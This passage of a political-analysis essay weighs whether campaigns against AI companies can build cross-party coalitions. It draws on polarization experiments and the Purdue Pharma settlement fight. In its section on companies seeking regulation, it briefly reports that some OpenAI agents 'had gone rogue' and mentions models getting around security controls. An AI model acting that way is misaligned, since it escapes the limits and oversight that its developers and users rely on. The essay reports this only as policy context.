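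In September 2025, Leicht argued more broadly against turning AI safety into a popular cause in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*. Technical arguments about losing control of an AI system don't draw crowds, he says, so organizers would have to use existing anger over jobs, inequality, the environment and big technology companies. These grievances are easier to understand than the concern about control, and could take over the movement, turning it into what he calls an "everything bagel of populist commitments".

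He also thinks a mass movement would be bad at changing its demands. Researchers don't yet know which rules will be most useful, and a rule that made sense two years ago may be useless today. Experts can quietly drop an outdated proposal, but a movement's members may see that as betrayal. Britain's Leave campaign held together people with very different complaints because they all wanted to leave the European Union, but AI safety has no single demand like that.

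Leicht's best example only partly supports his argument. He credits the 99–1 vote to public opposition that senators believed was genuine, and says that Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn voiced it. It is plausible, as he argues, that opponents could have dismissed the callers as paid if safety groups had spent the previous year organizing the populist right. But Bannon casts tech executives as the enemy, so on Leicht's own account, hostility to the industry helped win one of safety advocates' few victories. His objection is to outsiders manufacturing that hostility.

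By the summer of 2026 he was worried about what an anti-AI coalition would ask for. He told the podcast ChinaTalk that people who fear for their jobs want companies to stop deploying AI. They might be satisfied if a company kept its best systems in-house. People who fear losing control of those systems could see this as worse, because the company would keep improving them where outsiders couldn't watch. Both groups could march for a "pause" and mean different things by it.

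Leicht would prefer small groups with a clear interest of their own, such as artists campaigning on copyright. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* instead accepts political fights over AI itself but tells safety groups to stay out of all others, endorse almost nobody, and cultivate champions in both parties. It warns that "regulate tech companies" already sounds left-wing and "beat China" right-wing. Under either proposal, a group could fiercely criticize OpenAI and still avoid becoming an arm of the Democratic Party.

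Some people who worry about AI catastrophe don't accept the advice. One reader of the essay said safety advocates had missed a chance by keeping away from the left, whose distrust of commercial motives might have stopped some advocates from joining the AI companies. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that everyday worries about jobs and surveillance could lead people to worry about the larger dangers. Alex McCoy, who works on the left for the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that people who talk about present problems may well "believe in Skynet" too, referring to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. He may be right about what people believe, but Leicht doubted which of their worries politicians would act on.

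### Companies that ask for rules

Another reason not to treat all AI companies as one enemy is that some of them are asking for regulation. On September 9, 2026, in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, called for mandatory national safety requirements based on what AI systems can do. Reuters noted in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) that the call came after some of OpenAI's own AI agents had gone rogue.

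The proposal is fairly specific. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*, it includes:

- common methods for testing models, with independent assessment
- stronger cybersecurity and clear rules for reporting incidents
- monitoring for misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend
- prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls
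- an evaluation of alignment that a model has to undergo before the company deploys it.

OpenAI also backed four California bills, and it now hopes that state laws will form a national baseline until Congress acts. A year earlier, in a letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation "without improving safety", and asked what would have become of the Space Race if California had tied up its aerospace firms in regulations. OpenAI has wanted a single national standard throughout, but it now asks for that standard to be compulsory.

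Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has gone further in some respects. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he asked the government to take on the power to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set out in law, according to Saunders in *AIPolitics 21*. His September 12 essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposed placing outside evaluators inside the companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally, the news agency ANI reported. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. More than a thousand employees of AI companies also signed a petition asking the federal government to help set the pace, a Democratic House candidate in Virginia wrote in The New Republic that month.

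Such support helps people who want a law. A senator who hears from one company that a testing rule is impossible can ask why another has requested it. The companies also disagree in their political spending. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) found that the $43.3 million that AI super PACs had spent on congressional races by June reflected rival views within Silicon Valley. Hostility toward all AI companies alike could waste this advantage. Suppose one company supports a testing law and another pays to defeat it, and campaigners print posters calling both chief executives crooks. The first company would have annoyed its investors and gained nothing, so it would have little reason not to join the second next time.

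The reply is that companies endorse the rules they can shape. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53, the state's AI safety law, and Fortune (2026) reported the suspicion that stricter rules might also protect it from competitors. If compliance costs $20 million a year, OpenAI can easily afford it, but a start-up may close. Companies can also shape rules by weakening them. Heer cites a report that New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, rewrote her state's AI safety bill in language favored by tech interests that had held fundraisers for her. When the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, ran for Congress, an industry super PAC and its affiliates spent millions to beat him in the primary.

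Neither point proves that OpenAI and Anthropic are insincere. A rule can burden small rivals and still prevent accidents, and a mandatory evaluation before deployment would delay OpenAI's own products. It is better to judge the companies by what they do when a bill gets tougher than they had asked for, and by whom they pay to defeat. The Virginia candidate does roughly this. He attacks the investors who "bet big on Trump and federal preemption" and thanks people inside the industry who have spent years asking for federal action. But he also tells tech leaders to stop opposing candidates who want the reforms they themselves call for. His version of the villain frame is narrower and probably harder to reduce to a slogan.

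Anthropic's experience also complicates the idea that one party protects the industry. Saunders writes that two days after Amodei's June essay, the government used the power Amodei had described to shut off Anthropic's newest models, on verbal evidence and with none of the legal process he had asked for. Saunders considers the timing a coincidence. The episode fits Fortunato's argument in one way, since a president who dislikes independent regulators may still enjoy giving orders to companies. A company that relies on him for protection therefore has reason to want allies in the other party too.

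### Where the two views disagree on the facts

People who hope for a lasting coalition and people who expect a partisan split give different answers to these questions:

1. Do partisans dislike each other less when they have a common enemy? If they do, they may resist the first cue to separate. If not, the coalition depends on everyone continuing to get something out of it.
2. Does agreement on the culprit survive the choice of a remedy? Purdue Pharma is a good test, because hardly anyone defended the company.
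3. Can allies who oppose an industry for different reasons stay together for long, as religious conservatives and public health advocates would have to do against the alcohol industry?
4. When both parties attack the same companies but accuse them of different things, as with Big Tech, do they pass laws together?
5. Do industries under attack turn to one party, or do they pay both? The pessimists' sequence depends on the first answer.
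6. Do Republicans and Democrats hold the same things against AI companies, and have Republicans started to take Trump's side?
7. In Congress and in the 2026 midterm campaigns, does a politician's party already predict how he or she treats the AI companies?

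## Does a common enemy make partisans dislike each other less?

Psychologists have long argued that rival groups get along better when they face something difficult together. The classic evidence comes from a summer camp in Oklahoma in 1954, where the social psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues split 22 boys into two groups and had them compete for prizes. The groups soon insulted each other and raided each other's cabins. Shared meals and films didn't help, but the boys became friendlier after Sherif's team gave them problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start.

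The camp experiment is only limited evidence that a common enemy unites people, because the boys worked side by side to start a stalled truck, not to oppose an enemy. Neighbors preparing together for a zoning hearing are in a similar position, but a voter who reads that an AI company harms everyone has no such shared task. The boys had also belonged to their groups for only a few weeks, whereas many Americans have supported the same party for decades.

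The common ingroup identity model, which the psychologists Samuel Gaertner, John Dovidio and their colleagues developed around 1990, explains how a shared threat could affect people who never meet. A Democrat is also an American and perhaps a parent, and the situation affects which of these identities she has in mind. If someone threatens Americans, she thinks of herself as an American and sees Republicans as part of "us". She then judges them as generously as people usually judge their own side. In a campaign against an AI company, the larger group might be parents, workers or ordinary people.

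For this to work, the rivals have to agree on who belongs to the larger group. *An Online experiment during the 2020 US–Iran crisis* (Jahani, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment in which the political scientist Samara Klar encouraged Republican and Democratic women to think of themselves as women. Their bias against the other party grew, apparently because they had different ideas of what being a woman meant politically. Appealing to "ordinary people" could have the same effect if Republicans picture ranchers and Democrats picture nurses.

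### Feelings after reading about China and Russia

The most direct tests ask people to read about an enemy and then rate both parties on the feeling thermometer. *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (Myrick, 2021) did this with 2,500 American adults in June 2019. A fifth read nothing. The others read a short warning, adapted from a real US intelligence assessment, that China was expanding its military, spying on Americans and able to disrupt the electric grid. Some versions added that an "ideological battle" with China would threaten democracy and human rights, wording that should have been especially good at making people feel American.

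The gap between participants' ratings of their own party and the other party was one to three degrees smaller among those who had read about China. That difference could have been due to chance, and the ideological warning didn't help significantly. In September 2023, other researchers repeated the experiment with 3,335 Democrats and Republicans. They measured dislike in four ways: the thermometer, judgments of the other side's character, trust in the other party to do what is right for the country, and comfort with having its supporters close by. Dislike didn't fall significantly on any of them.

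A preliminary paper, *Do External Threats Reduce Affective Polarization?* (Kaiser and Seier, 2023), reported slightly more hopeful results from a study of Russia's invasion of Ukraine. In May 2022, about three months into the war, Kaiser and Seier gave each of 1,403 partisans one of three news articles. One described the invasion as a threat to American interests, another described the parties' disagreement over President Biden's handling of it, and the third explained how raindrops move on a car windshield. The thermometer gap was about 51 degrees among people who read about raindrops and 2.9 degrees smaller among those who read about the threat. This difference is small compared with the growth of the gap since the 1970s.

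Even this modest result is somewhat fragile. It was statistically significant by the usual standard only after Kaiser and Seier adjusted for participants' characteristics, and only because they had decided in advance to test for a decrease and not an increase. It would have narrowly missed that standard on the more common test, which checks for both.

The two papers give opposite answers to the question in their titles, but their estimates are close. Drops of one to three degrees and of 2.9 degrees are both compatible with a small real effect, which neither study was large enough to measure precisely. Neither provides evidence that an article about a foreign enemy makes Americans like the other party much more.

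There may be easier ways to get the same improvement. Kaiser and Seier mention an experiment by Matthew Levendusky in which reminding Americans of their national identity reduced the gap by 5.6 degrees. If feeling American is what brings people together, a reminder of what they share could work without an enemy.

### Cooperation with a supporter of the other party

People have nothing at stake when they rate a party, so Kaiser and Seier also had their participants play a game for money. A player and a partner each chose between two options, A and B, without consulting each other. If both chose A, the player earned 35 cents and the partner 5. If both chose B, the player earned 15 cents and the partner 35. If their choices differed, neither earned anything. Agreeing on B produced more money in total, but the player earned less than she would have if both had chosen A, and less than her partner.

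Among participants who had read about raindrops, 36% chose B when the partner supported the other party and 44% when the partner supported their own. Among those who had read about the invasion, the shares were 42% and 50%. Reading about the invasion made people more willing to compromise with supporters of either party, but they still favored their own side about as much. Kaiser and Seier suggest that people help their group when they believe someone is threatening it.

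This could be more useful to a campaigner than warmer feelings between partisans. A coalition against a company needs conservatives to accept some regulation they dislike and progressives to accept a weaker law than they want. The experiment suggests that a threat can make people more willing to make such a bargain, even if they still prefer their own party. But giving up 20 cents to a stranger is a much smaller concession than dropping a provision that a senator has promised her voters.

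Jahani and colleagues got a less encouraging result. Between October 2019 and January 2020, they recruited 1,670 Republicans and Democrats and had each read one of three articles. One was about prehistoric drawings in South Africa, another was about Fourth of July celebrations, and the third said that Russia, Iran and China were conspiring against American military and political interests.

Participants then estimated what percentage of recent immigrants had been to college, with extra pay for accuracy. Next they saw an estimate that supposedly came from a supporter of the other party. It actually came from a bot that always answered about 50 points away from the participant's own guess. Participants could then revise their guess, and the researchers recorded how far they moved toward the bot's answer. For example, someone who guessed 20% and was told that a Democrat had guessed 70% might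 move to 35% or stay at 20%.

Democrats reacted similarly whichever article they had read. But Republicans who had read about the enemies moved less toward the supposed Democrat than those who had read about the drawings. The Fourth of July article did not have this effect.

This is an imperfect measure of dislike. A person may ignore a stranger's odd guess without disliking the stranger, and Republicans may be particularly unwilling to trust a Democrat about immigration. But these problems affected every group alike, so they don't explain why the enemy article made a difference. The comparison involved only 314 Republicans, which is a better reason for caution.

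The survey at the end of the experiment helps explain the result. Republicans who had read about the enemies felt more American than other Republicans, as the common ingroup identity model predicts. But contrary to the model, they felt no closer to Democrats, apparently because they didn't think of Democrats as fully American.

### Suspecting the other party of helping the enemy

Jahani and colleagues think that people who already dislike the other party may suspect its members of sympathizing with the enemy, which gives them another reason to dislike it. On January 3, 2020, in the middle of the study, American forces killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, and prominent Republicans accused Democrats of mourning him. Republicans who took part after the killing were less willing to learn from the supposed Democrat than those who took part earlier, regardless of which article they read.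 But the researchers didn't control who took part when, and the Senate was also preparing to try Trump after his first impeachment, so the killing may not fully explain the difference.

Democrats may have felt a similar suspicion in 2022. In Kaiser and Seier's study, reading about the Russian invasion reduced the thermometer gap by 6.2 degrees among Republicans but didn't reduce it among Democrats. One possible reason is that Democrats remembered Russia's interference in the 2016 election on Trump's behalf and didn't see Republicans as allies against Russia. Another is that Biden was president. In earlier crises, the president's opponents often rallied to him more than his supporters did, because his supporters already backed him.

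People who read an article about the parties' quarrel over Biden's response felt much the same about the other party as people who read about the threat alone. Kaiser and Seier had expected the quarrel to cancel any benefit of the threat. Perhaps partisans can tolerate an argument over what to do about an enemy as long as they believe both sides oppose that enemy. A coalition against AI companies would need this tolerance, since its members already disagree about remedies.

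Unlike opposing a foreign state, opposing a company doesn't require Americans to rally behind a president, which removes one source of partisan resentment. But a company can openly fund politicians, appear with them and hire their former staff. Members of either party can conclude from donation records and a few photographs that the other party works for an AI company, whereas a Republican would need a conspiracy theory to believe that Democratic leaders work for Iran. A corporate enemy may therefore be more likely than a foreign one to make partisans suspect each other.

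### Agreement and friendliness between leaders

People also learn about an enemy from politicians, whom they may not trust. Myrick varied the source of the China warning. Among participants told that it came from nonpartisan experts, the gap between Republicans and Democrats in how threatening they considered China was about a third of the gap in a control group that read nothing. Among those told that the same warning came from the Trump administration, Republicans became more worried but Democrats didn't, and the gap was about twice as large as in the control group.

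The 2023 repetition produced a different result. It attributed the warning to Trump, Biden or nonpartisan experts, and support for tougher policies toward China rose in both parties regardless of the source. The researchers' explanation is that Democrats and Republicans had come to agree about China, so a warning from the other side no longer provoked an argument. In *The Elusive Consensus*, Lin and Ralston (2026) question how much Americans agree about China. People may still agree that China is dangerous while disagreeing about how to compete with it, and agreement about the danger would be enough to support the researchers' explanation. Even in this favorable setting, Democrats and Republicans didn't come to dislike each other less.

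Leaders may have to agree visibly about an enemy before it improves feelings between their supporters. In a series of experiments reported in *Us And Them*, Schwartz and Tierney (2025) gave Americans a vivid account of the Chinese threat. The account alone didn't reduce polarization. When participants also learned that policymakers agreed about the threat, polarization fell significantly, but people also became more willing to break the rules that restrain the use of force against China. The corporate equivalent might be public support for punishing a company without a fair hearing.

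Such agreement among leaders has become harder to find. Myrick used a computer to analyze how members of Congress talked about foreign adversaries, and found some evidence that the parties' language about a country used to become more similar during a crisis with it. This is no longer usual, and in many recent crises their language has become more partisan.

It also isn't clear which part of an alliance between leaders makes their supporters dislike the other party less. Supporters might see the other party as closer to their own views, or they might take their leaders' friendliness as permission to be friendly themselves. Huddy and Yair (2020), in *Reducing Affective Polarization*, tested these possibilities separately in two experiments with 937 partisans in total. Participants read an invented news story about a meeting in a Washington restaurant between the Senate leaders Chuck Schumer,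 a Democrat, and Mitch McConnell, a Republican. In some versions the two men laughed and hugged, and in others they swore and argued loudly. The story also varied, independently, whether they compromised on immigration or refused to.

Friendliness improved participants' opinion of the other party, but compromise didn't. In the first experiment, the warm encounter raised ratings of the other party by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with a version that left out how the men behaved. In the second, ratings were 0.04 higher after the warm encounter than after the hostile one. When the other party's leader compromised, participants noticed and saw that party's position on a border wall as more moderate, but they didn't like the party any better.

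This makes it less likely that passing a law together will reduce dislike. Schumer and McConnell's imaginary deal resembles what happens in Congress more than a statement that everyone hates the same company does. Sanders and Bannon agreed about the companies at the Pro-Human Assembly but showed little of the warmth that worked best in Huddy and Yair's experiments.

Other evidence suggests that agreement can reduce polarization. Huddy and Yair mention an experiment by Rasmus Skytte in which politeness between politicians and agreement on issues each did so. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) reports a similar result for Democrats. Its "Outgroup-Agree" treatment lowered affective polarization by 6.7 points among Democrats and 3.7 among Republicans. The two groups' opinions on the issues didn't converge significantly, but both came to see the parties as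 much closer together.

Among Republicans, however, a treatment called "Outgroup-Disagree" lowered affective polarization by almost as much, 3.2 points, so agreement may not have caused the drop. A third treatment, "Ingroup-Disagree", reduced Democrats' affective polarization by 5 points, but their warmth toward their own party also fell by 3.2 points. Much of that reduction may therefore have come from disappointment with their own side. A campaign that accuses both parties of having sold out to a company could have the same effect.

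Agreeing on a villain might still improve feelings between partisans more than a compromise would. A compromise makes each side accept something it didn't want, and partisans may see that as a defeat. A Republican who learns that Democrats blame the same company he does doesn't have to give anything up yet. Shared blame could therefore improve feelings more early in a campaign than during the negotiations that follow.

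### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments measured feelings within minutes of the reading. Kaiser and Seier, whose participants typically finished the whole session in about eight minutes, say they learned nothing about long-term effects. An article still had an effect in the middle of a war, which suggests that people respond to a threat mainly while they are thinking about it.

Myrick used Gallup polls to compare Republicans' and Democrats' approval of the president before, during and after past security crises. The gap between the parties narrowed during crises, but usually only slightly and briefly. The changes lasted somewhat longer after crises that turned violent. Whether it was an election year mattered two to four times as much as whether there was a crisis. After the terrorist attacks of September 11, 2001, partisan dislike fell for a while, but within two years the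 gap in presidential approval was the largest recorded up to that point.

Approval of a president is only a rough measure of feelings about the other party, since a Democrat can support a Republican president in a war without liking Republican voters any more than before. But the timing is a concern for anyone hoping to unite voters against AI companies during a campaign season. People hear most about a political villain just before an election, when the parties are also spending the most to turn voters against each other.

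Unlike a news article, a campaign can remind people of the enemy every week. A chatbot that harms a child or a data center that hums all night may also hold people's attention without help from campaigners. If the effect depends on attention, it could last as long as the problem does. But people might equally get used to the enemy and return to their older quarrels, as they did after 2001.

### When Americans choose an economic enemy

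The enemies in these experiments are nearly all foreign states, so the experiments are weak evidence for the claim about companies. *Us vs Them* (Gennaioli, Schwerter and Tabellini, 2026) is more relevant because some of its participants thought about billionaires or big business. The researchers surveyed 12,960 Americans in three waves between March 2023 and October 2024 about economic issues such as inequality and the estate tax, and cultural issues such as immigration and abortion.

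Before giving their opinions, one group chose the economic enemy they saw as the greatest threat to people like them. The options were tax-evading billionaires, big business, Wall Street lobbyists, communists, trade union activists, and people who could work but prefer welfare. Another group chose a cultural enemy from a list that included supporters of the National Rifle Association and of Black Lives Matter. A control group gave their opinions first and chose their enemies afterwards, so that thinking about enemies couldn't affect their answers.

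Thinking about an enemy increased disagreement on the issues by 8% to 35%, although participants received no new information. This happened because they started to think like typical members of the group they felt they belonged to. Naming big business might make someone sympathize more with people who want government to help the poor, while naming welfare recipients had the opposite effect.

Asking Americans about an economic enemy doesn't unite them, because they choose different ones. Roughly six in ten people in the control group named billionaires, big business or Wall Street, and the rest named communists, unions or people on welfare. A campaigner who attacks "the rich" may remind many conservatives of what they dislike about the left. Naming one unpopular company could avoid this, since conservatives can blame OpenAI without feeling that they have joined a movement against wealth.

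But the experiment also partly supports McCoy and Somer's idea that a new conflict can displace an old one. People who thought about an economic enemy showed less conflict between cultural groups, relative to conflict between economic groups, than people who thought about a cultural enemy. The change came from people with mixed views. About 17% of the control group saw business or the wealthy as the economic threat but named a left-wing cultural enemy. These people resemble the populist right, and a campaign that keeps their attention on economics may bring some of them closer to progressives.

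Gennaioli and colleagues measured people's beliefs about issues, not their feelings about the other party. Their participants could have moved toward progressive views on the estate tax while still despising Democrats.

### An experiment with a corporate villain

None of these experiments tested whether blaming a company changes how partisans feel about each other. A direct test would have to separate the effect of having a villain from the effect of learning that the other party agrees, because campaigns normally combine the two. Researchers could randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to six groups and have each group read a different article about a real case of harm from an AI product.

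| Group | What participants read |
|---|---|
| Unrelated article | Something that has nothing to do with AI or politics |
| Harm | What happened to the victims, without blaming anyone |
| Harm and agreement | What happened, and evidence that voters of both parties want the problem fixed |
| Villain | What happened, and evidence that a particular company knowingly caused it |
| Villain and agreement | The evidence against the company, and evidence that voters of both parties blame it |
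| Villain and protectors | The evidence against the company, and evidence that politicians from the reader's rival party protect it |

Participants would rate each party separately, so that researchers could tell whether participants had come to like the other party more or their own party less. They would also rate the other party's voters and politicians separately, because a Republican might come to like Democratic neighbors without changing his mind about Schumer. Then they would play Kaiser and Seier's game with an opponent and say which of several laws they would accept.

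If people in the "Villain" group felt warmer toward the other party than people in the "Harm" group, blaming a company would have an effect of its own. If "Harm and agreement" worked as well as "Villain and agreement", campaigners could get the same benefit without making anyone a villain. Colder ratings of the other party in the "Villain and protectors" group would support the pessimists, especially if they outweighed any improvement elsewhere.

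If ratings varied as much as they did in Kaiser and Seier's sample, the study would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a three-degree difference. That is 8,400 people for six groups, and twice as many to detect an effect of that size in each party separately. The researchers should question everyone again a month later, preferably after some participants have read a statement by their own party's leader defending the company. An improvement that disappeared by then would be of little use to a coalition that has to last through a fight in Congress.

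Researchers can't use an article to test the argument that people learn to trust each other by working together, which is closer to what happened at Sherif's camp. They could instead ask a local group fighting a data center to let them pair its volunteers at random, either with a supporter of the other party or with one of their own, and send the pairs to knock on doors for a month. A second set of volunteers, also paired at random, could campaign for something without a villain, such as a new library. If volunteers in mixed pairs came to like the other party more, and by about the same amount in both campaigns, then working together changed their minds and having the company as an enemy made little difference.

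## Purdue Pharma: did agreement on the culprit survive the choice of remedy?

American politicians who blamed Purdue Pharma had to agree on its punishment, which participants in these experiments never had to do. Purdue launched OxyContin, a strong opioid painkiller, in 1996 and promoted it to doctors as less addictive than other painkillers. It pleaded guilty to a felony over those claims in 2007 and paid more than $600 million. In November 2020 it pleaded guilty to three more felonies, listed in the Department of Justice's *Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma Pleads Guilty to Fraud and Kickback Conspiracies*: one conspiracy to defraud the United States and violate drug law, and two conspiracies to pay illegal kickbacks. According to the department, Purdue admitted selling opioids to healthcare providers it had reason to believe were diverting them to abusers. Members of the Sackler family,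 which owned the company, paid $225 million to settle the federal government's civil claims but admitted no wrongdoing.

Bereaved parents, people in recovery, journalists and state attorneys general campaigned against the Sackler family. Parents left pill bottles outside Purdue's headquarters in Connecticut and demanded that Harvard take the Sackler name off a museum building. Nearly every state sued the company, and about half sued the Sacklers themselves.

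### The hearing of December 2020

On December 17, 2020, the House Oversight Committee questioned David Sackler, his cousin Kathe Sackler and Purdue's chief executive, Craig Landau. Democrats controlled the committee, but many of the speakers' parties would be hard to guess from the committee's transcript, *The Role of Purdue Pharma and the Sackler Family* (2021). Jim Cooper, a Tennessee Democrat, told David Sackler he wasn't sure he knew of a more evil family in America. Kelly Armstrong, a North Dakota Republican, read out OxyContin's annual sales, which rose from about $1 billion in 2007, when Purdue first pleaded guilty, to more than $3 billion in 2010. Kathe Sackler had testified that she could find nothing she would have done differently, and Armstrong told her to look at her "own damn balance sheet". Armstrong, a former criminal defense lawyer, said that a client who sold five of the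 pills on the street could face at least ten years in prison.

Other Republicans also drew on their own experience. Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former police officer, asked how people on the street could have known how addictive the drug was before Purdue's board did. Carol Miller of West Virginia asked whether the Sacklers had ever visited Appalachia to see the damage. David Sackler said he had been there on vacation. James Comer of Kentucky, the committee's senior Republican, said its members seldom agreed across party lines but all found the family's actions sickening.

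Even so, members disagreed somewhat about who else was to blame. Gary Palmer, an Alabama Republican, partly blamed President Obama's Affordable Care Act. He argued that it encouraged the use of painkillers by tying some hospital payments to patients' satisfaction, though OxyContin had been on sale for 14 years when the act passed. Jamie Raskin, a Maryland Democrat, blamed the Justice Department for treating Purdue leniently in 2007. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, welcomed the outrage on both sides but wished politicians had felt it during the crack epidemic, which devastated Black families.

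Comer also objected to the hearing's timing. Purdue had filed for bankruptcy in September 2019, and a mediator was still trying to arrange a settlement with the states, cities and victims who had claims against it. Comer said none of the parties to those talks thought a hearing was a good idea, and he feared it would delay or reduce the victims' money. The committee's Republicans repeated this complaint that day in a press release, *Opioid Epidemic Hearing Wrap Up* (House Oversight Committee, 2020), and also accused the Sacklers of profiting from human misery. Both parties wanted to be seen helping the victims, but Democrats wanted to expose the family in public, while Republicans put more weight on getting a deal done.

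### How attorneys general divided over the settlement

State attorneys general had already split over this choice. In September 2019, the Sacklers offered to give up Purdue and pay about $3 billion of their own money. The company would become a trust, and its profits from selling drugs would go to the communities that had sued it. Of the 36 states and territories that responded to NBC News for *At least 18 states reject settlement with OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma* (2019), 18 opposed the deal and 18 favored it. Sixteen of the opposing attorneys general were Democrats, and 15 of those in favor were Republicans.

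Republicans generally argued that settling immediately was better than years of uncertain litigation, while Democrats said the settlement raised too little money and didn't hold the Sacklers accountable, according to the Associated Press' *States Split by Party on Accepting Purdue Pharma Settlement* (2019). The Petrie-Flom Center (2019), a health law center at Harvard, pointed out that the deal contained less cash than the family had taken out of Purdue over the previous decade.

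The positions were sometimes closer than the party split suggests. Josh Stein, the Democratic attorney general of North Carolina, helped negotiate the deal, then rejected it. He told the Associated Press that almost every state would have signed if the Sacklers had guaranteed the full payment. Tom Miller, a Democrat from Iowa, called it a close decision with good arguments on both sides. The Republican-led offices in Idaho and New Hampshire rejected the offer, while the Democratic attorneys general of Michigan and Mississippi accepted it.

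Party may have predicted the answer so well because Democrats and Republicans saw the case differently and faced different political risks. NPR's *Partisan divide grows over opioid settlement plan* quotes Richard Ausness, an expert on opioid litigation at the University of Kentucky, who thought Democrats were more likely to see the case as a moral crusade. Republicans tended to have closer ties to the drug industry and had been more reluctant to sue corporations. Those who did sue could get into trouble with other conservatives. Mike Hunter, Oklahoma's Republican attorney general, won $270 million from Purdue, but The Wall Street Journal's editorial board accused him of scapegoating drug companies, and he barely survived a primary in which his opponent attacked him for hiring outside lawyers. The political scientist Paul Nolette told the Associated Press that Democrats had faced a backlash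 years earlier over foreclosure settlements, and saw political risks in not pushing for more.

Luther Strange, a Republican former senator and attorney general of Alabama, also helped the Sacklers. He had led the Republican Attorneys General Association, which received more money from Purdue than its Democratic counterpart did. In public, Strange argued that opioid lawsuits set a dangerous precedent because states could use the same legal theory against almost any industry. NPR found that he was also working for members of the Sackler family and, at one of the association's meetings, had lobbied Republican attorneys general to accept the deal.

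Strange's role partly fits the pessimists' account, in which an unpopular industry looks for protection from one party. But he could appeal to Republican attorneys general through their existing dislike of lawsuits against business, without making them like the Sacklers. They could continue to condemn his clients while accepting their offer. Some states also needed cash quickly or had laws that made it hard to sue the family, so nobody can say how many attorneys general he persuaded.

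### How the states came back together

The hardest issue was immunity for the Sacklers. People who go through bankruptcy usually have to give up most of what they own before a court releases them from their debts. The Sacklers hadn't filed for bankruptcy, but the plan a bankruptcy judge approved in 2021 would have protected them from civil lawsuits over opioids in return for $4.3 billion. It would have bound even those who objected, so a state that expected to win $500 million from the family at trial would have had to drop its case.

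Opposition from attorneys general shrank as the Sacklers raised their offer.

| Proposal | What the Sacklers would pay | Attorneys general opposed |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 offer | About $3 billion | 25 states and the District of Columbia, mostly Democrats |
| 2021 plan | $4.3 billion | Eight states and the District of Columbia, all Democrats |
| 2022 revision | Up to $6 billion | The nine who had opposed the 2021 plan dropped their objections |
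| 2025 settlement | About $6.5 billion | None of the 55 who were eligible to join |

Maura Healey, the Democratic attorney general of Massachusetts and the first to sue individual Sacklers, accepted the 2021 plan after the family agreed to make millions of documents public as well as pay more. The remaining objectors appealed, and in December 2021 a district judge ruled that the bankruptcy court had no authority to make them give up their claims. The ruling gave the objectors more bargaining power, and the Sacklers raised their offer again.

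The Justice Department continued to challenge the plan through the US Trustee, its watchdog for bankruptcy cases. In *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma*, decided in June 2024, the Supreme Court ruled five to four that bankruptcy law doesn't allow a court to shield people who haven't filed for bankruptcy from claims like these unless the claimants consent. Neil Gorsuch wrote the majority opinion, joined by three other Republican appointees (Clarence Thomas, Samuel Alito and Amy Coney Barrett) and one Democratic appointee, Ketanji Brown Jackson. Brett Kavanaugh wrote the dissent, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, also a Republican appointee, and two Democratic appointees, Sonia Sotomayor and Elena Kagan. Kavanaugh argued that the ruling would hurt opioid victims by destroying a settlement that most of them supported.

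The justices' votes are poor evidence that left and right had united against the Sacklers. The justices were interpreting a law that applies to every bankruptcy, and the dissenters weren't defending the family. But the case does show that people who agree on a culprit can disagree over a remedy for reasons unrelated to party. Mostly conservative justices gave Democratic attorneys general the rule they had fought for in 2021, while two liberal justices sided with Kavanaugh, who, like Comer, was concerned about the victims' money.

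After the ruling, any new deal could protect the Sacklers only from claims by people who agreed to it. The states negotiated a $7.4 billion settlement, with about $900 million from Purdue and the rest from the family. All eligible states and territories joined it in June 2025, according to KTVU's *$7.4 billion Purdue Pharma, Sackler family opioid settlement now in effect*. The settlement took effect on May 1, 2026, and Purdue ceased to exist. *Attorney General Tong Announces Purdue Pharma to Dissolve Today* (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, 2026) adds that the Sacklers can never again sell opioids in the United States, and that they and Purdue must publish more than 30 million documents.

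Democrats didn't get everything they wanted. In 2020, Healey opposed turning Purdue into a public trust because she thought the company should close and governments shouldn't profit from OxyContin. But a new company, Knoa Pharma, still makes opioids. The New York Attorney General's Office reports in *Attorney General James Announces Shutdown of Opioid Manufacturer Purdue Pharma* that a nonprofit foundation owns Knoa, that Knoa may not advertise its opioids or lobby, and that some of its surplus goes to state, local and tribal governments.

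By late 2026 the states had secured a settlement from the Sacklers but were still collecting the money. The family was due to pay $1.5 billion when the settlement took effect and another $1.4 billion in installments by May 2029. Individual victims will share $865 million, but Finance News Network's *Purdue Pharma Re-emerges as Nonprofit Entity* mentions their frustration at the obstacles to getting paid. On October 28, a bankruptcy judge refused to let Richard Sackler, David's father and a former head of Purdue, stop the sale of his Connecticut mansion. Colliander (2026) reports in *Sacklers lyxvilla ska säljas* that the proceeds will go toward the settlement.

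Both parties can claim they were right. The Sacklers will pay more than twice what they offered in 2019, as Democrats had hoped. But Republicans had warned that refusing the offer would mean years of delay, and the settlement took effect more than six and a half years after Purdue filed for bankruptcy. A county that needed treatment beds in 2020 may have lost more by waiting than it gained from the larger payment.

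### The SACKLER Act and the turn to the border

While the attorneys general bargained, Democrats in Congress tried to change bankruptcy law. Carolyn Maloney of New York, who chaired the Oversight Committee, and Mark DeSaulnier of California introduced the SACKLER Act in March 2021. It would have stopped people who hadn't filed for bankruptcy from using another party's bankruptcy to escape government lawsuits. According to the House Oversight Committee Democrats' *Bipartisan Attorneys General, Career Prosecutor, and Advocates Urge Congress* (2021), the bill had more than 55 cosponsors by June.

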